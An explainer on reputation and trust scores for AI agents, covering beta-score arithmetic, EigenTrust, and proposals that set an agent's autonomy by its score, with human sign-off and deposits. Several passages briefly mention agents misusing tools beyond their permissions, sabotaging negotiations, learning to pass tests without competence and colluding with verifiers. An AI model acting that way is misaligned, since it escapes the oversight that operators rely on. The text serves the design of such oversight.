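# Reputation and trust scores for automated agents

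## What reputation and trust scores are and how they are computed

A reputation or trust score is a number that sums up how well a person, company or program has behaved, so that others can decide whether to rely on them. Auction sites such as eBay first brought these scores to the web. Since 2025, many designers have attached them to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks for somebody with little supervision.

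A shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and recommends a refund or a refusal, and a member of staff approves or corrects each recommendation. After twenty requests, the staff have found eighteen recommendations right and two wrong, and the shop must decide whether the agent may now issue refunds without review. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight for high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". That is sensible, but the shop still has to decide how to weigh two mistakes against eighteen successes, especially if one mistake cost five dollars and the other five thousand. It also has to decide whether a score alone, however high, should determine what the agent may do without asking, and how much to trust a score based on sparse, late or false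 feedback. Feedback can miss undeserved refunds, for example, because the customers who receive them seldom report the mistake.

### Reputation, trust and autonomy

A rater is any person or program that gives feedback on an agent. In the shop, the raters are staff. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the raters are other agents. Each runs a watchdog, such as a second language model, that checks incoming messages and marks the sender 0 or 1.

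A reputation system collects feedback on an agent from many raters and publishes a summary of it. A trust model is a rule one party uses to estimate how likely an agent is to perform well, based on its own experience and others' reports. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a score, on a scale from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang illustrates the difference with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, he describes reputation as what a community can see, while trust belongs to one party and may rest on private experience that overrides the public view.

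For AI agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between reputation and trust. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold set for each task by whoever delegates it. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

Trust also depends on the task. Somebody may trust Bob to fix a car but not to mind a child, and an agent may be good at refunds but poor at tax questions. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) argues against single global scores because they assume that each agent is equally reliable at everything, which is false where agents specialise. It proposes a separate score for each agent at each skill. Each score then rests on less evidence, so the scheme lets evidence from one skill count partly towards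 another. This also lets an agent use a reputation earned at one skill to gain undeserved trust at another.

Even when an agent's score is perfectly accurate, the decision to rely on it also depends on the stakes and the alternatives. Jøsang gives the example of an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, despite having the same doubts about the rope. In the shop, the same score might justify letting an agent issue ten-dollar refunds without review, but not ten-thousand-dollar ones.

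An autonomy level is a step on a scale of what an agent may do without human approval. The shop might have three levels: recommend only, refund up to fifty dollars alone, and refund any amount alone. Researchers disagree on how to measure these levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some grade the agent's task performance, some its role towards the user, and others the user's role towards the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the user's role and treats autonomy as the designers' choice of how far the agent should run without the user's involvement. On that view, designers can make a very capable agent stop to ask at every turn and let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. Capability therefore doesn't determine autonomy, and anyone who wants to set the level by a score has to explain why the score should decide it.

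### The beta score

The standard way to turn a record into a number comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which addressed online trade between strangers.

Suppose the agent has an unknown true success rate p. Under a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. If the rate is p, the chance of a particular sequence with r successes and s failures is p^r × (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule gives the updated beliefs about p by multiplying the prior by that chance and rescaling so that the total probability is 1. The result is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1.

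A curve is awkward to publish, so the system publishes its mean. The rescaling constant is the integral of p^r × (1 − p)^s from 0 to 1, which equals r! s! / (r + s + 1)!. Averaging p puts one more factor of p inside the integral, which gives (r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!. Divide the second by the first and nearly everything cancels:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record scores 1/2. The shop's agent, with 18 successes and 2 failures, scores 19/22, or about 0.86. The raw success rate is 0.90, and the difference comes from the prior, which works exactly like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to every record. Jøsang and Ismail's own example has 7 successes and 1 failure, which gives 8/10. They call 0.8 the most likely value, which is a little loose: it is the average of the curve, whose peak lies at 7/8. (They also stretch the published rating to run from −1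 to 1, a change of units and nothing more.)

Taken at face value, a score of 0.86 means the shop can expect about 136 bad decisions in the next thousand. That may be fine for recommendations that a person will check anyway, but it is a lot for payments.

Successes and failures also move the score by different amounts, even when every outcome has equal weight. A success on the twenty-first request raises the score to 20/23, or 0.87. A failure lowers it to 19/23, or 0.83, and the agent then needs seven successes in a row to exceed its earlier score. Many recent designs, such as the one in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), add a failure weight, so that one failure counts as much as several successes.

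The counts can be fractions, so a rater who is half satisfied can report half a success and half a failure. Jøsang and Ismail also let the total weight of a report grow with the value of the transaction, so that many small sales do not outweigh one large one. The shop could likewise give a $5,000 refund more weight than a $5 one, whether the refund counts as a success or a failure.

### How much evidence stands behind a score

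An agent with one good outcome in two tasks and an agent with 100 in 200 both score exactly 0.5, but people would not treat them alike, because the second has a much longer record. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) uses this pair of records to argue that trust needs two numbers, a probability and a certainty. In a beta distribution, the width of the curve already represents the certainty.

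| Successes, failures | Score | Range that holds the true rate with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 100, 100 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 18, 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 180, 20 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The shop's twenty requests are consistent with an agent that gets 30% of requests wrong and with one that gets only 3% wrong. Two hundred requests with the same success rate would rule out both of those error rates.

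Wang and colleagues reduce the width of the curve to a single number, which they call certainty. With no evidence, the curve is a flat line at height 1. Evidence raises parts of the curve above that line and lowers others below it, and certainty is the area between the curve and the line where the curve is higher. Certainty is 0 with no evidence, 0.25 after a single failure, and close to 1 after a hundred failures without a success. For the two records with equal successes and failures, it is about 0.19 after two tasks and 0.8 after two hundred. Certainty also falls when the evidence conflicts. If two agents have each done a hundred tasks, the one that succeeded half the time leaves more doubt about its true rate than the one that always succeeded. A cautious shop would set a minimum for both the score and the certainty, which it can't do if the system passes on only the score.

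### Old evidence and graded ratings

An agent's past successes predict its current behavior less well after the vendor swaps the underlying model or someone rewrites the instructions. Jøsang and Ismail account for this with a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the old counts each time a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a success from one report ago counts for 0.9 and one from ten reports ago for about 0.35.

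Discounting old reports also limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted counts can never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, however long the agent works. A flawless agent's score therefore cannot exceed 11/12, about 0.92, and will never reach a threshold of 0.95. With a factor of 0, only the latest report counts, and the best possible score is 2/3. In Jøsang and Ismail's test of 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones, a lower factor made the score settle faster at its new value, but that value was less extreme.

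Success and failure are also a crude pair of boxes. A refund can be right but slow, or right but rude. Jøsang and Haller extended the method to graded ratings in 2007 by replacing the beta distribution with its many-valued relative, the Dirichlet distribution. As Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, set it up, each of k rating levels gets its own estimate:

(ratings at that level + 2/k) / (all ratings + 2)

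With two levels, this is the beta score. With five levels, from worst to best, suppose one agent receives ten middling ratings and another receives five of the worst and five of the best. The first agent's estimate for the middle level is 0.87, and the second's is 0.45 for each extreme. If each set of estimates is reduced to a single average, both agents score 0.5. Losing this distinction is dangerous for refunds, because an agent that is always so-so needs very different supervision from one that alternates between perfect and disastrous.

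These methods are still in use. The 2026 watchdog system starts every rating from the same uniform prior and decays old counts. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2002 formula, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, to negotiating language models. Five agents bargained over a series of twenty projects. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every deal to fail. After each game, the models counted the others' good and bad acts, and ordinary code turned the counts into scores. The researchers counted a detection when an honest agent gave the saboteur its lowest score. In the main setting, the beta score detected the saboteur in 89.5 to 95.4 percent of assessments. Two rival methods had the language model produce the score itself. Each did better than the beta score with one model and clearly worse with the other,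 so only the beta score stayed above 89 percent with both.

Two results from that experiment matter to anyone considering basing permissions on a score. First, the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about where a newcomer starts, because the models reported far less bad evidence about it than good evidence about the honest agents. Its score was low only relative to theirs, and a fixed cutoff of 0.4 would have let it through. Second, the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement, which rose by up to 23 percentage points only when the agents also had instructions on how to use them.

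### Adding other parties' reports

Twenty refunds is a small sample, but other shops may use the same agent, and their evidence can be combined by adding up the successes and failures. If a second shop reports 7 successes and 1 failure, the joint record is 25 successes and 3 failures, and the score is 26/30, or 0.87. The order in which reports are added does not matter, but no evidence should be counted twice. Jøsang therefore wants raters to pass on only what they saw first-hand, since a shop that repeats what it heard from a third shop adds no new evidence.

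Should a stranger's word count as much as one's own experience? Jøsang and Ismail discount it by the rater's own record. If feedback about the rater stands at R good and S bad, its report of r successes counts as

2Rr / ((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

successes, and its reported failures shrink in the same proportion. A single reported success from a rater with a record of 1,000 good and 0 bad keeps practically its full weight. From a rater with 5 and 0 it counts as 0.63, with 3 and 3 as 0.29, and from a rater with no record at all as nothing.

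That leaves the problem of rating the raters. EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks in which some users served fake files, computes all users' scores together. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, has each user count its good downloads from every other user, subtract the bad ones and set negative results to zero. The user then divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to one. A user's global score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's own global score. Because this definition is circular, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users. In every round, a fixed share of trust goes to a few users whom the designers trusted from the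 start, which prevents a group of users who rate each other highly from accumulating all the trust. The scores are purely relative, so two users with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. The method also treats a user with whom one has had bad dealings the same as one never met. The shop could use EigenTrust to find the highest-ranked of five agents, but not to determine whether that agent is good enough to pay out money on its own.

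Kamvar and colleagues also make a leap when they expect users who serve honest files to be honest about others. Jøsang separates doing a job well from recommending others who do, since a friend may know an excellent mechanic without being able to fix a car. Good work is some evidence of good judgement about others' work, but how much is an open question, and attackers are likely to exploit it.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

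The arithmetic above is sound. Whether the number means anything depends on four conditions outside it.

The beta model assumes that an agent has a fixed success rate. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) shows that it is a special case of a more general model, in which the rate at each step is set equal to the rate at the step before. Wang and colleagues state that their agents behave according to a fixed type, whatever rewards or penalties they face. Their model is meant to tell good agents from bad, not to make agents good. Yet Jøsang and Ismail recommend reputation systems because a record that others will see gives people a reason to behave well. That aim is hard to reconcile with a fixed success rate, because if the score changes conduct, the rate being estimated changes in response to the estimate.

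Outcomes must be independent, so that each adds new information. This seems doubtful for software. If the shop's agent misreads a clause of the returns policy, it will misread that clause every time it comes up. A hundred successes on requests that don't involve the clause are hardly evidence of how the agent handles it.

A score is accurate only if the feedback behind it is honest and complete. Jøsang cites a study of eBay in which 60.7 percent of buyers and 51.7 percent of sellers left a rating. He finds these rates surprisingly high, because a rating benefits strangers and not the person who writes it. Jøsang and Ismail say that negative feedback is especially hard to elicit. If failures go unreported more often than successes, the score will be too high, and collecting more feedback the same way will not correct it.

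Finally, each agent must keep one lasting identity. Jøsang and Ismail assume that participants are who they claim to be and cannot change names, and they leave enforcement to others. Without enforcement, an agent with a bad record can take a new name and return to 0.5, the score that the uniform prior gives every new agent. An agent with 1 success and 4 failures, for example, would otherwise score 2/7, or about 0.29.

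An example from Jøsang and Ismail violates several of these conditions at once. Three men offered a fake painting on eBay, and the price had reached $135,805 when the buyer grew suspicious and the sale collapsed. Two of the men had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one big fraud.

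Designers of AI agents disagree about whether a score should determine an agent's autonomy. Some think a well-made score can do so, with tight limits for low scores and minimal intervention for high ones. Others would allow this only if the operator has put down a deposit that it would lose for misconduct and independent checks support the agent's record. A third group thinks autonomy should depend on the task, the possible harm and the controls around the agent, rather than on its track record.

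## The case for letting a score set an agent's autonomy

Supporters of score-based autonomy start from the complaint that fixed permissions are too loose for bad agents and too tight for good ones. Suppose the shop lets every agent issue refunds of up to fifty dollars without review. An agent that gets one request in five wrong can then keep wasting money on small refunds, while one that errs once in a thousand requests must still wait for a member of staff to approve a refund of fifty-one dollars. Raising the limit would reduce delays for the reliable agent but let the unreliable one waste more money, and lowering it would do the reverse.

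*SoK* (2025), a survey of how language-model agents get their permissions, calls it hazardous to grant permissions in advance to agents whose behavior varies from run to run. It proposes allowing an action only if its risk is within the system's current level of trust. The risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread.

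Having people review everything is often impractical. If the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, that is 33 hours of checking, or more than four full-time staff. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who must verify long chains of reasoning while switching between tasks stop detecting errors reliably. In some jobs, people are also too slow. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes cloud networks in which a failure can spread within seconds, while engineers need minutes or hours to investigate. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes the dilemma this way: "heavy human oversight limits scale, while broad autonomy outruns accountability."

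So the shop has to stop reviewing some agents, and it needs grounds for choosing which. A vendor's description explains what an agent is for, and a benchmark measures how a model did on somebody else's tasks, but only the agent's record shows how it handles this shop's returns policy. *KYA* (2026), a design for a trust layer around agents, gives an example in which two agents get identical scores based on their tools and settings, even though one is idle and the other has tried fifty times in the past hour to use a tool it should not be using.

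A record can also show that an agent has changed. *Soei* (2026) proposes autonomy levels for coding agents and would demote an agent automatically if a model upgrade worsened its measured results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, sums up this position in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), writing that autonomy "must be earned through demonstrated trustworthiness".

### Many credentials instead of one number

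In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the broadest version of the idea, which they call graduated authority. Agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. This makes supervision cheaper, because a buyer can spend less on checking an agent it trusts more. Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to behave better, because a damaged reputation means less paid work later.

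An agent can cheat a single score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. One proposed remedy is to replace the score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each certifying one skill in one setting. A buyer who needs a legal document translated would look for agents with a legal translation credential from a body the buyer respects, and an agent's record of handling easy refunds would not count.

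Permissions then depend on both the credentials and the task. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent whose reputation exceeds a threshold gets a standing permission. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare, it gets access only for the task at hand, and a person must approve where appropriate. If the agent's score drops suddenly, the system immediately cancels its active permissions, including those it has passed on to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues only proposed this system and did not build or test any of it.

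Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, develop the portfolio idea further, also without testing it. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Every entry on a card records the method used to verify the result, and stronger methods count for more. Static analysis of code ranks below automated tests, which rank below an expert trying to break the result. A policy engine uses the relevant card to decide which jobs the agent may take, what data and tools it may use, and how closely to check its work.

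In their example, a financial contract that holds $10 million needs a security audit. Agent Alpha has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, plus ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Agent Beta has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88 percent success rate, plus 30 security audits that experts reviewed and found successful 85 percent of the time. A single overall score would favor Alpha. The policy engine ignores both agents' debugging records, discounts Alpha's security tasks because only scanners checked them, and favors Beta.

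That is clearly the better choice of the two, but it may not be good enough. Beta's beta score for security audits is about 0.83, and with only 30 audits behind it, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.93. An auditor that fails one time in six may not be reliable enough to handle $10 million unsupervised. The cards also usually have the least data on the jobs where reliability matters most.

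### Slow promotion and fast demotion

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, also set autonomy separately for each skill, and describe how an agent moves between levels. At first the agent only watches people work. With a person's authorization, it moves to a sandbox, where it writes drafts and a supervisor reviews every one. At the next level, its outputs can be used, but a person must approve each one before it has any outside effect. At the top level, the agent acts alone under monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

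After the sandbox, promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. The rate must be lower than it was three batches earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling. If the organization has a validated way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also meet a quality threshold. A person must then authorize the promotion, and the system records who did. The system automatically lowers the agent's level if the correction rate rises above a limit or the agent's inputs become too different from those it has seen before. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorization.

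Suppose the shop uses batches of twenty refunds and a ceiling of 10 percent. An agent that needs 5, 4, 3 and then 1 correction in successive batches qualifies, because its correction rate fell from 25 percent to 5 percent. But read literally, the rule never promotes an agent that needs no corrections in any batch, because zero is not lower than zero. Changing "lower" to "no higher" would fix this. A trial of the rule would probably have exposed the problem, but Weber and Taneja's pilot did not move any agent up or down a level. It had a language model grade the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition.

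*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the beta score directly in a system that controls which information an agent may see and act on. Level 0 is for the most sensitive information and the most trusted agents, and an agent cannot see information with a lower level number than its own. If an agent misuses a piece of information, for example by acting outside its task or producing harmful output, its level immediately becomes one more than the level of that information, so it can no longer see information at that level.

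Oddly, this means an agent loses the most access for the smallest breach. A level 0 agent that misuses a level 0 secret drops to level 1, but if it misuses a nearly public level 3 record, it drops to level 4 and loses access to levels 0 through 3. There is a logic to this, since an agent that can't handle less sensitive material has no claim to more sensitive material.

Promotion is much slower. The system computes a beta score from the successes and violations in the agent's last 100 operations. If the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98, the agent moves up one level. A larger jump requires a record of 150 or 200 operations.

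With every operation at weight 1, an agent needs at least 49 successes without a violation to exceed 0.98. A full window of 100 operations just passes with one violation (100/102, or 0.9804) and fails with two (0.971). The formula gives a failure the same weight as a success of the same kind, so the harshness comes from the instant demotion.

The operations do not all have weight 1, however. Li and colleagues weight each by the sensitivity of the information involved, using c × e^(−k × level), so that an agent can't move up a level by handling trivial information. They leave the constants c and k open, and some choices make promotion impossible. If both equal 1, an operation on level 1 information counts for 0.37. A level 1 agent has access to nothing more sensitive, so even 100 perfect operations count as fewer than 37 successes. Its score tops out at 0.974, which is too low to ever reach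 level 0. A larger c would fix this, but whoever sets the constants has to notice the problem first.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark with 332 scenarios of deceptive screens and messages and 25 in which several agents compete for shared resources. These scenarios test coordination and resistance to attack, but not whether agents that pass the 0.98 threshold go on to behave well with their new access.

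### Three strikes in AGENTCAP

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a gate between the agent and its tools. For each action, the agent must ask the gate for a short-lived permit, and the gate refuses if the agent's score is below the level the action requires. Every agent starts at 0.8. After an anomaly the gate multiplies the score by 0.7. After a normal outcome it closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1:

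after an anomaly: new score = 0.7 × old score

after a normal outcome: new score = old score + 0.01 × (1 − old score)

Each normal outcome shrinks the gap between the agent's score and 1 by 1 percent. After three anomalies the gap is 0.726, and it must fall to 0.2 for the score to return to 0.8. That takes ln(0.2/0.726) / ln(0.99) normal outcomes, which is just over 128, so the agent needs 129.

| Anomalies in a row | Score | Normal outcomes to return to 0.8 | Effect |
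|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | Full starting access |
| 1 | 0.560 | 79 | No actions that require 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 111 | No write access |
| 3 | 0.274 | 129 | Sandbox, all permits revoked |

The sample policy for a bank requires a score of 0.8 to send money, which is also the score an agent starts with. One anomaly on the first day therefore bars the agent from payments until it has had 79 normal outcomes. The 129 in the last row is somewhat theoretical, because the gate first checks whether the agent is in the sandbox and, if it is, refuses the request. That refusal counts as another anomaly and lowers the score further. Under the rule as published, an agent that has fallen that far can't recover on its own, so somebody has to let it out of the sandbox.

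These scores work more like a fuse than like a beta score, which estimates a success rate. An agent at 0.56 may have succeeded at everything but its latest task. A fuse seems right for stopping an agent that an attacker has taken over, but the score also drops whenever the gate refuses a request, and the gate sometimes refuses for procedural reasons. For example, the bank's policy requires an agent to check the balance before it sends money. An honest agent that asks in the wrong order loses 30 percent of its score, and after three such mistakes in a row it is put in the same sandbox as a hijacked agent.

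Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested how much the settings matter by varying the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds, one at a time, across 23 configurations. The gate sandboxed the misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies and still granted the one legitimate request in every trial. This supports the claim that the rule stops a repeat offender. But the trials didn't measure how often an ordinary agent that makes occasional mistakes would lock itself out over a month of the shop's real refunds. Their larger tests, on benchmarks of attacks against agents, measure the whole gate, and the trust score is only one of its checks.

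### Job titles, rings and tiers

Other designs base their levels on human careers. *The Agentic Trust Framework* has four: an Intern only observes, a Junior recommends, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal acts alone within its domain. An agent needs at least fourteen weeks to become a Principal: two as an Intern, four as a Junior with more than 95 percent accuracy, and eight as a Senior with more than 99 percent. For each promotion it must also pass a security review, show business value, have no critical incidents, and get approval from named people, including a risk committee for the top level. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

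The Cloud Security Alliance reports that an unnamed healthcare IT team started its agent as an Intern after a near miss with an over-privileged automated workflow. The team then promoted the agent to Junior, where staff approved more than 95 percent of its recommendations without changes. The account ends at that level, so it shows that a team can run the lower half of the ladder, where the score has not yet replaced human approval of every action.

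Microsoft has released a public preview of software that uses a score to set an agent's autonomy. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes a score from 0 to 1,000 that places agents in four "rings". Below 400 an agent can only read, inside a sandbox. From 400 it can use standard tools, from 700 it can coordinate other agents, and from 900 it has full system access. New agents start at the bottom. If more than 1 percent of an agent's actions violate policy, the software restricts the agent until it recovers. It is useful that the thresholds are adjustable, because an agent in the top ring can modify the policies themselves, and it seems strange to let any score grant that power.

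Scores in the toolkit also fall when an agent is idle, so a refund agent that works only in the holiday season would be treated almost like a new agent each December. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which an idle agent keeps its beta score. The evidence behind the score shrinks, however, so new outcomes move it more.

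Johnson's protocol requires a minimum number of interactions as well as a minimum score before an agent gets any privileges. This prevents a newcomer from gaining privileges after two lucky successes, which would give it a score of 0.75. Newcomers' contributions go to a sandbox queue, established agents may review the work of others, and trusted agents may file disputes. Johnson also argues for enforcing these limits in software, because many agents keep no memory between sessions. Such an agent may not know that it has been punished, so removing its access works where a warning would not.

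Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents of seven behavioral types, some of them harmful. Under moderate adversity, the protocol's precision (the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance) was 0.826, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. Under stress, it was 0.807, compared with 0.740. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 percentage points of precision under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress. These results are decent evidence that a score can determine how much an agent's opinion should count. The simulation never triggered the protocol's sanctions, so it provides no evidence about demotion.

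### Results from a working network

The best evidence for the whole position comes from Malik, of Microsoft Azure Networking, who describes a system of agents that repairs faults in a cloud network with millions of customers. The system has five autonomy levels. At level 0, the agent suggests a repair and an engineer carries it out. At level 1, the agent acts after approval, and at level 2 it acts first and an engineer reviews the action afterwards. At level 3, it handles approved categories of fault without people, and at level 4 it may also refine its own procedures.

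To be promoted, an agent must meet the threshold on each of five measures for a minimum period: how often it resolves incidents correctly without help, how long it takes, how often it acts needlessly or wrongly, how often the system has to undo its actions, and how often engineers overrule it. An agent that is fast but often overruled is therefore not promoted, although its speed might have offset the overruling if the measures were averaged.

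Demotion works separately for each category of fault. If the agent starts failing at one kind of repair, it drops a level for that kind and keeps its autonomy elsewhere. If failures spike across all categories, the entire system can fall back to only giving advice. The shop could easily copy this. An agent that begins to mishandle refunds for damaged goods would lose the right to issue them on its own, but could go on refunding late deliveries.

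After several months of gradual deployment, the agents resolved more than 90 percent of incidents in well-understood categories without human help. Repairs that used to take hours took minutes. Fewer than 5 percent of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of these affected customers.

These are impressive results on real work, but it is unclear how much the promotion rule contributed to them. Malik gives no incident counts or promotion thresholds, and doesn't compare the results with those of the same agents on fixed permissions. The agents also operate inside hard limits that apply at every level. The system blocks any action that could affect too many devices, takes a snapshot of each device before changing it, and restores the old state if a health check fails afterwards. Network repair suits this approach unusually well, because an automated check can soon show whether a repair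 worked, and a bad repair is easy to reverse. A wrong refund is harder to detect and reverse, since nobody may ever notice it and the customer already has the money.

### Where people still decide

Many of these designers do not let the score raise an agent's autonomy by itself. Weber and Taneja require a recorded human authorization for every increase, and so does the Cloud Security Alliance. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), an untested position paper, is stricter. It lets a program lower an agent's level for a skill after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it. It also requires approval for refunds above a threshold, legal commitments and hiring decisions, no matter how good the agent's record is. In all three designs, the score can reduce autonomy without human approval, but it is only evidence for a person deciding whether to increase it.

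Li and colleagues are an exception, because their system gives the decision to a "verifier", a large reasoning model with a higher trust level than anything it judges. This keeps people out of the decision and raises the question of who gave the verifier its higher trust level.

Human sign-off mostly does not bring back the bottleneck that the score was supposed to remove, because deciding once whether an agent may handle late deliveries takes far less time than checking a thousand refunds a day. The main weakness is the evidence that the person sees. Both the correction rate and the acceptance rate depend on attentive reviewers, and Weber and Taneja admit that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped looking. If an agent gets 10 percent of refunds wrong and tired staff catch only four in ten of those mistakes, its recorded acceptance rate is 96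 percent, enough to clear the 95 percent bar for promotion to Senior. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and any shop that intends to promote an agent on its acceptance rate should do this first.

Supporters of this position concede other limits. *KYA* does not claim that its default weights are optimal, and leaves calibrating them on field data to future work. Larsen and Moghaddam say it is an open question how outcomes other than severe regressions should change a skill's level, which is a large gap in a scheme built on levels. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a reliable agent could lose its reputation because it faithfully carried out a malicious customer's instructions, and they want audits that separate the agent's failures from its user's.

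Chishti and colleagues take the most precautions against misleading scores. They expect agents to learn to pass the standard tests without real competence, and agents and verifiers to collude on false approvals, so they would assign verifiers at random and keep changing the tests. Their marketplace also supplements the record by requiring each agent to put up collateral, which it loses if it performs badly. The less evidence there is on an agent's relevant card, the more collateral it may have to put up.

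## The case for backing scores with deposits, checks and spending limits

Chishti and colleagues ask for collateral mainly when an agent has little track record. Others would ask for it even when the record is long and excellent, because an operator may gain more by using a good reputation to cheat than by keeping it, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay tried to do. On this view, a shop can use scores to help choose among agents, but not to make them behave well.

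### Why newcomers start with low trust

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what happens when an identity reset (swapping a ruined account for a new one) is free.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, round after round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round a fraction α of the players leave for good, and newcomers replace them.

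When names are permanent, one rule keeps everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last round, and they cheat anyone who broke it. Breaking the rule gains a player 1 extra point now. If the player is still in the game next round, which has probability 1 − α, they get −1 instead of 1 and so lose 2 points. Breaking the rule therefore brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, meaning no more than half the players leave each round.

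When new names are free, a player can cheat for the extra point, return as a newcomer and find others cooperating again. A harsher rule, under which everyone cheats forever after anyone's first offence, would in theory restore full cooperation, but one malicious player or one typing error would end it.

Under a sturdier convention, newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly for a while before cooperating with them. A cheat who changes names has to go through this treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, and this is unavoidable as long as names are free.

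A new agent's starting score affects whether an operator gains by abandoning a bad record. In AGENTCAP, an agent with three anomalies needs 129 normal outcomes to regain its starting score, but it would need none if its operator could open a new account. Microsoft's toolkit and the Cloud Security Alliance both start new agents at the bottom, so in effect every new agent has to earn trust. This also takes work from the shop. If its staff check a new agent's first 500 refunds at two minutes each, they spend almost 17 hours, even if the agent was reliable from the first day.

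Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to reduce this loss. An entry fee makes it expensive to start over under a new name, so others can trust newcomers at once, but it shuts out honest participants who expect to earn little. The alternative is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider gives each person one name per community, unconnected to the person's real name, and refuses to issue a second. This achieves as much cooperation as real names would. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the operator, since one operator can run a thousand agents.

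### When a reputation is worth more spent than kept

Friedman and Resnick's players have the same amount to gain in every round. An agent that handles money gets more business as its reputation improves, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem.

An agent's reputation level measures how good its ratings are, and its maturity measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the numerical tests, v is the square root of level times maturity, so an agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.4 gets 60 percent of the maximum business, while an agent with no track record gets none, even if its ratings are excellent.

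In each period, the agent can stay honest or cheat. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on every dollar of business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the money in its hands, pays a cost c to get back into business, and starts again with low level and maturity.

The market may also require a stake, which is money the operator deposits in advance and loses if the agent cheats. The stake is k dollars per dollar of business. Each dollar deposited costs the operator a dollars per period in forgone earnings. β measures patience as the value today of a dollar received next period.

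Today's best choice depends on what the agent will do later, so the general model needs a computer. But there is an exact formula for the limiting case in which honest work changes an agent's standing extremely slowly. In that case, honesty pays when

(f − a × k) × v / (1 − β) ≥ (θ − k) × v − c + β × V₀

The left side is the fee income minus the cost of the deposit, summed over all future periods. The right side is the amount the agent can take, minus the lost stake and the reset cost, plus the discounted value V₀ of starting again as a newcomer.

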